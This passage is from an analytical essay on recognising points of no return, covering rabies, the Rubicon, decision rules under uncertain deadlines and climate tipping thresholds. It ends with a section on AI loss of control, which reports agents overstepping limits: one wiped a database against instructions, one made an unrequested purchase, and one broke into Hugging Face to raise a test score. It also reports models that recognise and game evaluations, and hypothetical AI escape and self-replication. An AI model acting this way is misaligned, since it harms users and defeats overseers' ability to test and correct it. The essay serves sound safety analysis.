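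Doctors can recognise that a patient has passed a point of no return even if they can't calculate that point. People usually catch rabies from the bite of an infected dog, and the virus then travels along the nerves to the brain, typically over two or three months. Prompt vaccination, with antibodies for serious wounds, almost always prevents the disease. Once symptoms appear, almost every patient dies. Tens of thousands of people die of rabies each year, and doctors have documented only a few dozen survivors.

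A doctor who sees the symptoms can therefore be very confident that the patient has passed the point of no return, but can't tell how many days earlier that happened. A vaccine needs a week or more to produce enough antibodies, so it is probably already too late for it to save someone who will fall ill tomorrow, even though nothing shows it yet.

Other points of no return are easy to recognise at the time because somebody chooses to pass them. In January 49 BC Julius Caesar stood with a legion at the Rubicon, a small river that separated his province from Italy. Roman law forbade a governor to bring his army across. According to the biographer Suetonius, Caesar told his companions that they could still turn back, but that once they crossed the bridge everything would depend on the sword. He knew where the line was because the law had fixed it, and he decided himself when to cross.

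Even so, civil war may have been avoidable after that night, because Caesar and his rival Pompey went on exchanging peace proposals for weeks. Caesar recognised at the time that he could no longer claim to be a governor who had obeyed the law. The idea that he also made war unavoidable that night comes more from hindsight. Suetonius wrote about 170 years later, when everyone knew how the war had ended, and Caesar's own account of it doesn't mention the Rubicon.

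In the first two cases, the actor had few options and a lot of experience of how each one works. A crew can stop or go, and engineers have measured both. Doctors have few treatments for rabies and a long record of these failing once symptoms begin, so they don't need an exact theory of the disease. Caesar had no comparable cases to learn from, but he didn't need any because people had set the boundary themselves, as they do with a deadline for appeals or a signature on a contract.

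The failed declarations lacked these advantages. Farmers, governments and plant breeders had far more ways of responding to a food shortage than Ehrlich could list, and he had no comparable period of population growth to learn from. Iran and its opponents kept reacting to each other. The physics of Arctic sea ice is better understood, so scientists could correct the error about it within a few years, without waiting to see what happened to the ice.

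### Why nobody knows how often people get it right

People recognise most points of no return at the time, if every crossing counts equally. Airlines operate more than 35 million flights a year, and on nearly all of them the crew knows when it has passed V1, the speed beyond which it is too late to abort the takeoff safely. The claim that people usually need hindsight is plausible only for complicated events with few precedents, such as wars, collapses and technological change, and even for those nobody has reliably measured how often it is true.

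Calculating what share of points of no return were declared at the time would require a list of all of them, including those that nobody noticed. Historians have studied the outbreak of war in 1914 for more than a century and still disagree about when the point of no return came. For most events, nobody has tried to identify one.

The best-known declarations are a biased selection. People remember Ehrlich because he was very confident and badly wrong, while an official who correctly wrote in a memo that a bank was past saving is unlikely to become famous for it. The cases of Iran, food, sea ice and Hungary are well known partly because the declarations failed or the declared point kept moving. They show how such claims go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

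Researchers would also have to decide what to count. The seven Israeli statements could count as seven failures, as one failure that several people repeated, or as a correct forecast about enrichment followed by a separate claim about bombing. Some declarations can't be judged yet. According to NSIDC, scientists found in 2014 that an irreversible loss of ice had begun in part of West Antarctica, but the loss may take centuries.

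A researcher could get a better sample by searching newspapers from a single year, say 1990, for every claim that something had passed or was approaching a point of no return. People who don't know what happened next would write down the outcome and time limit each speaker seems to have meant. The researcher would look up the results only after that. Many of the claims would probably be too vague to score, and it would be useful to know what proportion were.

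## Acting before the date is known

If people usually recognise a point of no return only after crossing it, a decision-maker who waits to be sure will usually act too late. Acting on every warning, however, would mean responding to many false alarms. Where engineers can calculate a viability kernel, the set of states from which a system can still be kept within its limits, they can keep the system inside it. Elsewhere, a decision-maker can estimate the probability that the point of no return falls in each year, then use those estimates to compare the consequences of waiting with those of acting.

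### When to stop waiting

Suppose a government is considering a protective measure that takes d years to work and costs c a year. If the crossing comes before the measure starts to work, the government loses L. Let f be the density of the crossing date, meaning the probability per year of crossing at a given time.

A government that starts at time t has its protection from t + d. Waiting another year saves c, but also delays the protection by a year, and the crossing may come in that year. The chance of this is about f(t + d). The government should therefore keep waiting only while

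f(t + d) × L < c

Suppose the density rises steadily from zero in 2030 to 0.1 per year in 2050, by which time the crossing is certain to have happened. The loss is 100, the measure costs 2 a year until 2050, and it takes three years to work. The two sides of the rule are equal when the density reaches 0.02, in 2034. The government should start three years earlier, in 2031, which is 13 years before the median crossing date of 2044.

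| Start | Protection from | Chance of being too late | Expected loss | Cost of the measure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2030 | 0% | 0 | 46 | 46 |
| 2031 | 2034 | 4% | 4 | 38 | 42 |
| 2041 | 2044 | 49% | 49 | 18 | 67 |
| 2044 | 2047 | 72% | 72 | 12 | 84 |
| Never | – | 100% | 100 | 0 | 100 |

If the government knew that the crossing would come in 2044, it could start in 2041. Because it doesn't know the date, it should start ten years earlier, in 2031. The estimates can be rough, because starting four years too early or too late adds only 4 to the total. Years without visible change are no reason to postpone the start, since a crossing usually has no visible signs.

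With a smaller loss, the government may do better not to act. If L is 15, each extra year of waiting adds at most 1.5 to the expected loss and saves 2, so the government should never act. If L is 30, the rule gives a start in 2040, but the total is then about 33, compared with 30 for accepting the loss. The rule gives the best time to start, but the government still has to check that starting is better than doing nothing, which in this example is true only if L is above about 34.

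The chance of a false alarm can also reverse the case for acting. Suppose there is an even chance that no point of no return exists. The probability density for its date halves, the best year to start moves to 2035, and the expected total loss is 38, compared with 50 for never acting. If the measure also causes disruption that adds a one-time loss of 15, the total rises to 53 and the government should not act.

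The rule treats the crossing date as fixed, but some measures postpone the crossing, which is another reason to start early. According to the University of Exeter's *Act now to prevent climate change reaching point of no return*, economists who modelled a climate tipping point of uncertain date found that it raises the cost of a tonne of carbon emitted now by 50 to 200%. The increase depends on how much damage the tipping point would cause and how quickly people would feel it.

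### What waiting can teach

So far the government has learned nothing by waiting, but often it would learn something. Economists call the value of that learning quasi-option value. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced the idea, and the French economist Claude Henry reached it independently in the same year. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) sets it out in a two-period model.

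Suppose a company wants to dam a valley. The dam would earn 5 in the first period and 50 in the second, or 55 in total. The untouched valley is worth nothing in the first period and either 20 or 70 in the second, with equal probability, and people will find out which before the second period begins. Leaving the valley alone for good is worth 45 on average. The dam has a net value of 10 in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, so a planner relying on that analysis would build it.

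The company could instead wait, then build the dam if the valley turns out to be worth 20 and leave it alone if it is worth 70. This plan is worth 60 on average (half of 50 plus half of 70), which is more than building now. If the company expected to learn nothing by waiting, its best plan would be to build the dam late, which is worth 50. Learning adds the other 10, which is the quasi-option value. Even without learning, the chance to build late is worth another 5, the difference between 50 and the valley's average value of 45. In Traeger's version of the rule, an irreversible project should go ahead now only if its net value exceeds the sum of these two values. Here the net value is 10 and the sum is 15, so the company should wait.

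Quasi-option value is a reason to choose whichever course is easier to reverse. People often cite it in support of early protection, because protection keeps the choice open, but sometimes doing nothing is easier to reverse. The OECD points out that the costs of a policy can also be irreversible, as when money is spent on equipment with only one use, such as fishing boats. If a government would have to close an industry for good or build a sea wall that it could never sell, the valley calculation applies to the protective measure and counts against taking it now. When both the harm and the remedy are permanent, the government has to estimate both option values. It may do better with a partial measure that it can later extend or cancel.

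Long build times weaken the case for waiting. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, finds that uncertainty discourages investment when a project is quick to build, but that some uncertainty encourages it when the build time is long enough. In the model of *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, firms facing long build times respond to uncertainty by investing slightly earlier and building smaller plants. Both papers are about profit-seeking firms, so they are only a rough guide to disasters, but starting early and small also suits a government that doesn't know its deadline.

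### Deadlines for climate action

Climate scientists have calculated points of no return for a specified actor, threshold and time limit. *The point of no return for climate action* (Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues, 2018) calculates how late the world could start cutting emissions and still have a given chance of being below a temperature limit in 2100.

They built a simple model with random terms and tuned it to reproduce the range of results from a large collection of full climate models. In the model, fossil-fuel emissions would grow by 1% a year until the start date. After that, the share of energy from low-carbon sources, which was 14% in 2015, rises by a fixed number of percentage points each year, and the captured share of the remaining emissions rises at the same rate. At two points a year it takes 43 years to end fossil emissions, and at five points a year it takes 17. In an extreme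 case they end at once. The point of no return is the first start date for which too few of the simulated futures meet the limit:

| Pace of action | 1.5 °C, 67% chance | 1.5 °C, 95% chance | 2 °C, 67% chance | 2 °C, 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two points a year | 2018 | None left | 2035 | 2022 |
| Five points a year | 2027 | 2016 | 2045 | 2032 |
| All at once | 2034 | 2022 | 2051 | 2038 |

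The bottom row shows what was physically possible. The top row is closer to what governments might do, though its rate is still much faster than the low-carbon share was growing at the time. For the same limit and chance of success, the deadlines in the two rows are about 16 years apart. The accepted risk changes the deadline almost as much. At two points a year, the deadline for 2 °C is 2022 for a 95% chance of success, 2026 for a 90% chance and 2035 for a 67% chance. Removing large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air later in the century would postpone most of the deadlines by six to ten years.

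The chance of staying below 2 °C falls gradually with delay. At the slowest pace, it is 67% for a start in 2035 and 47% for a start in 2040, a drop of about four percentage points per year. By the waiting rule, a year's delay makes sense only if it saves more than 4% of what people would lose by exceeding the limit.

Aengenheyster and colleagues call the dates robust to within a few years, although changing the model's most sensitive parameter moved some of them by up to eight years. They also think the dates may be slightly too late, partly because the calculation considers only the temperature in 2100 and ignores any earlier breach of the limit. They expect people to recognise only in hindsight that a temperature limit has been crossed. Their model can average thousands of simulated futures, but scientists can observe only one real climate, and its temperature varies so much from year to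 year that they have to average it over a long period.

The deadline for acting depends on which outcome is to be avoided. *Investigating climate tipping points under various emission reduction and carbon capture scenarios* (2020) assumes that temperatures would jump by about six degrees if carbon dioxide passed 479 parts per million. In its model, emission cuts that began by 2024 would avoid the jump, but cuts that began in 2029 or later might not. These dates depend on the assumption that such a threshold exists.

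Whether it is too late to meet the 1.5 °C limit also depends on what counts as meeting it. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme called a temporary breach "inevitable", according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Four months earlier, Euronews' *World’s carbon budget will be exhausted in three years* (2026) had reported that some of the budget for staying within the limit remained. These statements are compatible because nobody expects emissions to end within three years. By any realistic standard, the point of no return has passed if the goal is never to exceed 1.5 °C, but there may still be time if the goal is not to be above it at the end of the century. Climate Analytics' *Way back from climate overshoot is clear, feasible and necessary* describes a path on which warming peaks at 1.7 °C and then falls back below the limit.

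### Exceeding a threshold for a while

Whether such a return would come soon enough depends on how quickly ice sheets, forests and ocean currents respond. Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, showed that warming can pass a tipping threshold and come back without causing the change, if it comes back fast enough. They used a rule that Ritchie (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, had helped to derive. The system does not tip if

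χ < 16 × τ² / t²

Here t is the time spent above the threshold, and τ is the time the system needs to recover from a small disturbance. The overshoot χ is the height of the peak above the threshold divided by the distance from the threshold down to the level where warming settles.

Imagine an ice sheet with a threshold of 3.5 °C and a recovery time of 50 years, in a world that ends up at 1.5 °C. If warming peaks at 4 °C, χ is 0.5/2, or 0.25, and the ice sheet can survive up to 400 years above the threshold. If warming peaks at 5.5 °C, χ is 1 and the limit is 200 years. For a forest with the same threshold but a recovery time of five years, the limits for those two peaks are 40 and 20 years.

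A higher peak in warming can be safer than a lower one if the temperature falls faster afterward. Ritchie and colleagues simulated the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), the system of currents that carries warm water north, with an assumed tipping threshold of 4 °C of warming. The AMOC collapsed when warming peaked 1 °C above the threshold and took 3,500 years to settle at 1.5 °C, but it recovered when warming peaked 2 °C above the threshold and settled in 1,150 years. For slow systems like this one, the point of no return lies beyond the tipping point, and how far beyond depends partly on how fast people can bring the temperature down.

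The models were very simple, and later work has mostly made the margin look smaller. *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024) finds that for large overshoots the safe time is substantially shorter than the rule suggests. One system can also push another over its threshold. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025), a review, cites an estimate that a temporary overshoot can raise the risk of tipping by up to 72%. *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar rule for a system driven by another.

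The threshold may not be a fixed temperature. *For Atlantic Circulation, a Faster Path to Slower Warming is Critical* (Sinclair, 2026) quotes new research which found that the AMOC has a stabilising mechanism too slow to keep up with present warming. In that case, the same amount of warming could cause a collapse if it came fast but not if it came slowly.

*Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks* (Möller, Högner and colleagues, 2024) estimates the probability of tipping with a model of the AMOC, the Amazon rainforest and the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica. If the world follows the policies of 2020 until 2100, warming peaks at about 3.3 °C, and the risk of tipping by 2300 is 45% (plausible range 23% to 71%) even if warming later falls to 1.5 °C. If warming peaks near 1.7 °C and is back below 1.5 °C by 2100, the risk is about 2%. But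 holding warming at 1.5 °C permanently gives a risk above 50% in the very long run, so a safe return has to bring it below 1.5 °C.

### Deciding in advance

The waiting rule needs estimates of f, L, c and d, and people under pressure can adjust any of them to justify another year's delay. They can make this harder by writing down in advance what would make them act. In January, the directors of the failing bank might have agreed that if nobody had committed to buying new shares by 15 March, they would open talks with the rival bank. This criterion specifies an observable condition, a deadline and an action, and it doesn't require proof that the bank is nearly lost. "When depositors start to withdraw their money" would be a poor criterion, because by then the rival may no longer want the bank.

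How much evidence to demand before acting depends on how the cost of a precaution compares with the loss it would prevent. If a precaution costs $5 and reliably prevents a $100 loss, it is worth taking once the chance of the loss exceeds 5%. By this test, even the 7.5% chance of enemy preparations in the earlier intelligence example could justify a precaution. Criteria for acting can be badly chosen, so people should be free to change them, as long as they record when and why.

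Recording forecasts with dates and probabilities helps improve the estimates. The directors can't score a forecast about a rescue that nobody attempts, but they could forecast the steps a rescue depends on, such as whether the rival will still be looking for a bank in April and how long regulators will take to approve a sale. If events they give a 70% chance happen only 40% of the time, they are too optimistic and should start earlier. The records will also help later investigators correct for hindsight.

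Rehearsals test whether an option exists and how long it takes. In the government's example, if a trial run shows that the measure takes six years to work, not three, the best start date moves from 2031 to 2028. Laybourn, Cox and colleagues (*Gaming Overshoot*, 2026) ran exercises in late 2026 to identify the capabilities that people would need as warming passes 1.5 °C. Security experts, policymakers and humanitarians responded to an imagined global climate emergency. Such exercises can reveal that two agencies each expect the other to act, but they can't show how an ice sheet would respond.

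The bank's directors can't safely test a sale in full, because the news might start a run on deposits. They can still test the steps that come before an announcement by having the accounts valued, drafting the contract and asking the regulator in confidence how long approval would take.

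## What this means for recognising loss of control over AI

A permanent loss of human control over AI would be an unprecedented point of no return. Whether anyone could recognise it depends partly on what "loss of control" means, and the main definitions differ on whether people could still recover.

### What counts as losing control

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which guides companies in complying with the EU's AI law, uses "loss of control" for cases where people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". That wording doesn't require the loss to last. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, point out that a literal reading includes incidents that have already happened. One coding agent wiped a live database after its user had told it to change nothing. OpenAI's agent Operator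 bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters meant to include such cases, because the code treats loss of control as a risk to the whole EU market, but even a loss on that scale might last less than a day.

Other definitions of loss of control consider whether people can regain it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, describes AI systems operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". The International AI Safety Report, an assessment backed by about thirty governments, used the same condition in 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* replaced that condition with a requirement that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

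Only a condition of this kind can make loss of control a point of no return, but its wording affects when that point is reached. "No clear path" describes what people know. Stix and colleagues discuss a fictional scenario in which an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. Nobody sees a clear way back, yet people eventually manage to take the systems offline. Under this wording, they had passed a point of no return only if options they had not yet found don't count. If the condition says "impossible" instead, they had clearly not passed one, because a way back existed.

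If recovery is "extremely costly", it is still possible. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), the most drastic response to a hostile AI system is to shut down critical infrastructure such as the power supply and accept catastrophic damage. A government that can do this has not passed its point of no return by the physical standard, but it has by the political standard if it would never accept that damage. Gruetzemacher proposes investments that would delay both points. Emergency switches that only people can operate would make recovery possible, though still damaging, in some cases where it would otherwise be impossible. Secure supplies of food and medicine would make officials more willing to use the switches.

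Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees of loss of control by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). "Deviation" is easy to contain and does less than about $1.4 billion of damage. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can contain it with difficulty. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. The team searched 130 works and found 40 scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough to price. Eight of these were bounded and four were strict.

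A point of no return depends on persistence, which this study can't measure separately because it used the same estimate of economic damage for both scales. If a program copied itself onto millions of computers, did nothing else and resisted every attempt to remove it, people would have passed the point of no return, but the damage might be small enough to count as a deviation.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as being able to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. Control comes in degrees and always belongs to a particular actor, so a company may keep control of its business while its customers lose control of their data. People can also lose control without any AI system gaining it, if AI disrupts something they depend on, such as the food supply. This definition specifies who loses control, which most definitions leave vague, but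 it doesn't require the loss to be final. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, also specifies who loses control, defining the loss as a state in which a system's human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes.

| Definition | When control is lost | Is that a point of no return? |
|---|---|---|
| *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* | People can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Not necessarily, since they may recover the ability |
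| *Singapore Consensus* | AI systems operate outside human control and there is no clear path back | Yes, if unknown options don't count |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Nobody controls the systems, and regaining control is impossible | Yes |
| The same report | Nobody controls the systems, and regaining control is extremely costly | Only for actors who can't or won't pay |
| *AI Loss of Control Risk* | The operator can't prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes | Possibly for the operator, but others may still be able to act |
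| Chin and colleagues | Somebody can't set goals and reliably achieve them | Not necessarily |

### Too late while the systems still obey

The point of no return can also come before any loss of control in these senses. Kokotajlo placed it on the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose most of their influence, and gave three examples in 2020.

In one scenario, a company has built a superhuman AI system and keeps it securely confined, but nobody knows how to make such a system safe. Rivals will soon build their own, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger. In another, many weak and narrow AI systems have spread through the economy. They make so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow development, even though safety research is falling behind. In the last, AI is good at little except persuasion, but persuasive tools have made public debate so tribal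 that neither companies nor governments will take the risk seriously.

In all three cases, people could still switch off every AI system. None of the three would count as loss of control under any definition in the table, except perhaps Chin's, even though Kokotajlo's group had run out of workable options.

Some of these losses of control would be easier to recognise than others. People inside the company with the confined system could work out that they were in trouble, because they would know they had no safety method and roughly how close their rivals were. The spread of profitable systems has no obvious date, but a historian could trace it through lobbying records and failed bills. Persuasion would be the hardest to recognise because it damages the judgement people would need to notice it. Kokotajlo adds that the group might become worse at seeking the truth, in which case its members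 could be wrong about whether they still had influence.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) extend the idea of slow loss to society as a whole and call it gradual disempowerment. In Chin and colleagues' summary of the argument, incentives could pull the economy, culture and governments away from what people want. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to keep workers healthy, educated or content. People could eventually lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, even though no AI system had rebelled.

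Gradual losses are hard to date mainly when nobody measures what is running out. Suppose a hospital runs on AI systems and could go back to working without them only if it still had at least 30% of the staff who originally knew how. If retirements halve their number every four years, the hospital loses this option after about seven years. Nobody makes a decision that day, and patients notice nothing. But a manager who counted the trained staff each year could predict the date and hold refresher courses before then.

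Researchers have begun to measure some of the skill people lose when they rely on AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. One study of one skill is weak evidence about society as a whole, but it shows that people can track this kind of loss while they can still reverse it.

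In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) describe an intermediate possibility, in which weaknesses accumulate for years until a trigger turns them into a loss of control. Later observers would probably date the loss to the trigger, as many people date the First World War to the assassination in Sarajevo, even if the last chance to repair the weaknesses had passed long before.

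### Unknown moves and unreliable tests

Chess programmers can calculate when a position is lost because the rules define every possible move, but nobody can list everything future AI systems will be able to do. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, new models abruptly raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. A list of an AI system's options drawn up a year earlier would have missed most of those vulnerabilities.

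Future human options are just as hard to list. People can repair the vulnerabilities, often with AI's help, and may find ways to use trustworthy systems to supervise doubtful ones. Analysts will place the point of no return too late if they overlook something an AI system could do and too early if they overlook something people could do, and they have no way of knowing which mistake is larger.

Developers test a model to find out what it can and would do, but it may behave differently when it suspects a test. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now regularly recognise test prompts as tests. The *Singapore Consensus* describes how this affected Apollo Research's testing of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 for alignment, meaning whether a model's behaviour fits what its developers intend. The model mentioned that it might be in a test so often that Apollo concluded the results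 could not provide reliable evidence of alignment.

Suppose a dangerous model would misbehave in a quarter of test runs if it never suspected it was being tested. Eleven runs would then give testers a 95% chance of catching it at least once. If the model suspects a test in nine out of ten runs and behaves well in those, it misbehaves in only 2.5% of runs, and testers need about 120 runs for the same chance of catching it.

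Even if a model often suspects that it is being tested, that doesn't show that it saves its bad behaviour for real use. A model that suspects a test just as often in ordinary use would have no way to do that. The behaviour depends on how well the model can tell tests from ordinary use, which can't be determined from a high rate of suspicion during tests alone.

Research on these questions also lags behind the models. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues rated 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and the ability to replicate. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, a rating of the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the event. They rated situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances,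 as weakly implausible. But the models in these studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, and Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that this puts their assessment a generation behind the most capable systems.

None of the 19 studies gave strong evidence that the same behaviour would occur outside the laboratory. Uuk and colleagues think responsible researchers may never be able to get such evidence for the most dangerous properties. The only fully realistic test of whether people could stop an AI system from spreading across the internet is to let one try to spread. The failing bank's directors had the same difficulty with a sale.

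### If nobody can look back

Historians of Rome and of July 1914 can correct contemporaries' mistakes because people survived, kept documents and remained free to argue about what had happened. A loss of control over AI might remove all three conditions. Stix and colleagues describe a strict form in which nobody is left to regain control, which means nobody could ask when it was lost either.

People could also survive a loss of control but be unable to investigate it. Uuk and colleagues warn that the most severe incidents may be impossible to detect or to trace to a cause. If AI systems managed the archives, historians would depend on the systems under suspicion to find and summarise the evidence. After gradual disempowerment, the records might be intact, but people might no longer see anything to investigate.

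Historians of collapse tend to study failures and overlook the states that recovered, but when a loss of control would leave no investigators, only the successes can be studied. If 100 worlds each went through one dangerous period and half of them lost control in this way, every investigator would live in one of the other 50 and find no such loss in the records. Those records would look the same if only one world had been lost. Philosophers disagree about how much people may infer from their own survival, but these investigators can't estimate the danger by counting past losses.

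People could still count smaller incidents and near misses, which leave witnesses and documents. Hindsight would work as it does elsewhere for anything short of a total loss of control.

### What developers have already tried

In one respect, AI is easier to study than most history. Developers can store a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), its training code and logs of what it did. They can also restart a saved model from the same state thousands of times, as Shen and colleagues did with their software-repairing agent. This lets them observe some counterfactuals directly, which historians can't do. The advantage is smaller if people can't understand the records, and the *Singapore Consensus* notes that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, which makes the oversight harder to check.

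Developers have also used some of their options for correcting a model, which is evidence that those options exist. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, a fault that its tests had missed. A company can withdraw an update like this while the model runs on its own computers. Once it publishes the model's weights, anybody can download a copy, and the company can't take those copies back. Publication is therefore a point of no return that people can recognise as it happens, because the company chooses when to publish.

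An AI agent broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. In July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

In November Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, though no incident had prompted the delay. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees away from work on more powerful models.

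The delay shows that a leading company can hold back under commercial pressure, which many people had doubted, but not that it could stop a system already resisting. The delay may also have little effect on when dangerous systems arrive. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that Amodei's plans were a step in the right direction but did not go far enough.

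Competition limits how much time one company can gain by pausing. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a company with a three-month lead stopped permanently while its rivals carried on at the same pace, it would delay the first dangerous system by three months at most. If all the US companies stopped together, they could gain about a year.

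Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and therefore probably an agreement with China. If that is right, neither Anthropic nor the United States has a good enough option alone, though a country that stopped first might persuade others to follow. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable and believes that companies can build AI safely. They therefore disagree about how much time safety requires, and so about who can still provide that time.

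Repeated delays can add up. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research on more powerful ones. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Both delays are longer than a single wait, presumably because each new generation of models brings another one. They aren't longer still because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might provide "an extra year or two".

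These estimates concern when dangerous capabilities arrive. Anthropic wanted the time for security and alignment work, which could make those capabilities less dangerous. Six weeks of work by 100 more people might matter more than any change in the arrival date, or it might achieve nothing, and we can't tell which from forecasts of that date.

The mathematician Olle Häggström considers slowing down inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares developers to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who doesn't know where the edge is. He thinks the driver ought to stop, and likens Amodei's first proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50, and the later details to slowing only to 85.

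In this comparison, slowing down is enough only if danger becomes visible some distance in advance. At the deceleration used earlier, 6 m/s², a car needs 52 metres to stop from 90 km/h, 46 from 85 and 16 from 50. If we ignore reaction time, a driver who can see 20 metres ahead is safe at 50 km/h but not at 85, and one who can see only one metre ahead isn't safe even at 15. People therefore have a reason to prefer slowing if they expect smaller incidents to give warning, and stopping if they expect tests to reveal nothing.

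### What an observer could justifiably say in December 2026

AI systems sometimes act against instructions, and some of these cases meet the literal wording of the EU code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, and the *Singapore Consensus*, published in July, use much stronger definitions of loss of control, and both concluded that the AI systems of the time lacked the capabilities to cause it. Developers have released more capable models since then, and reassuring test results are harder to trust when models can recognise a test. Confidence in that conclusion should therefore be lower now than in February, even without any sign that it has become false.

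Neither finding answers Kokotajlo's question, because the people trying to prevent a later loss of control could run out of options while every AI system still follows instructions. Determining whether they have would require naming those people, listing their options and estimating how likely each is to work. Nobody has published such an assessment with enough evidence to settle the matter, so it is unjustified to be confident either that it is too late or that there is plenty of time.

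Narrower claims are better supported. A company can delay its own training, as at least two have done, but it can't postpone the first dangerous system by much more than its lead unless its rivals also slow down. No one can yet reliably slow all the leading developers at once. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of those companies wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to do it, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar point to Fortune (2026) about Anthropic's earlier changes of pace, calling for predictable, verifiable slowdowns instead of "ad hoc" ones.

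Each of these claims names an actor and an option, so later events can count against it. If rival companies in the United States and China paused together for three months and inspectors could confirm it, an option that does not exist today would have become available. An observer could record now how likely they think this is to happen by the end of 2028.
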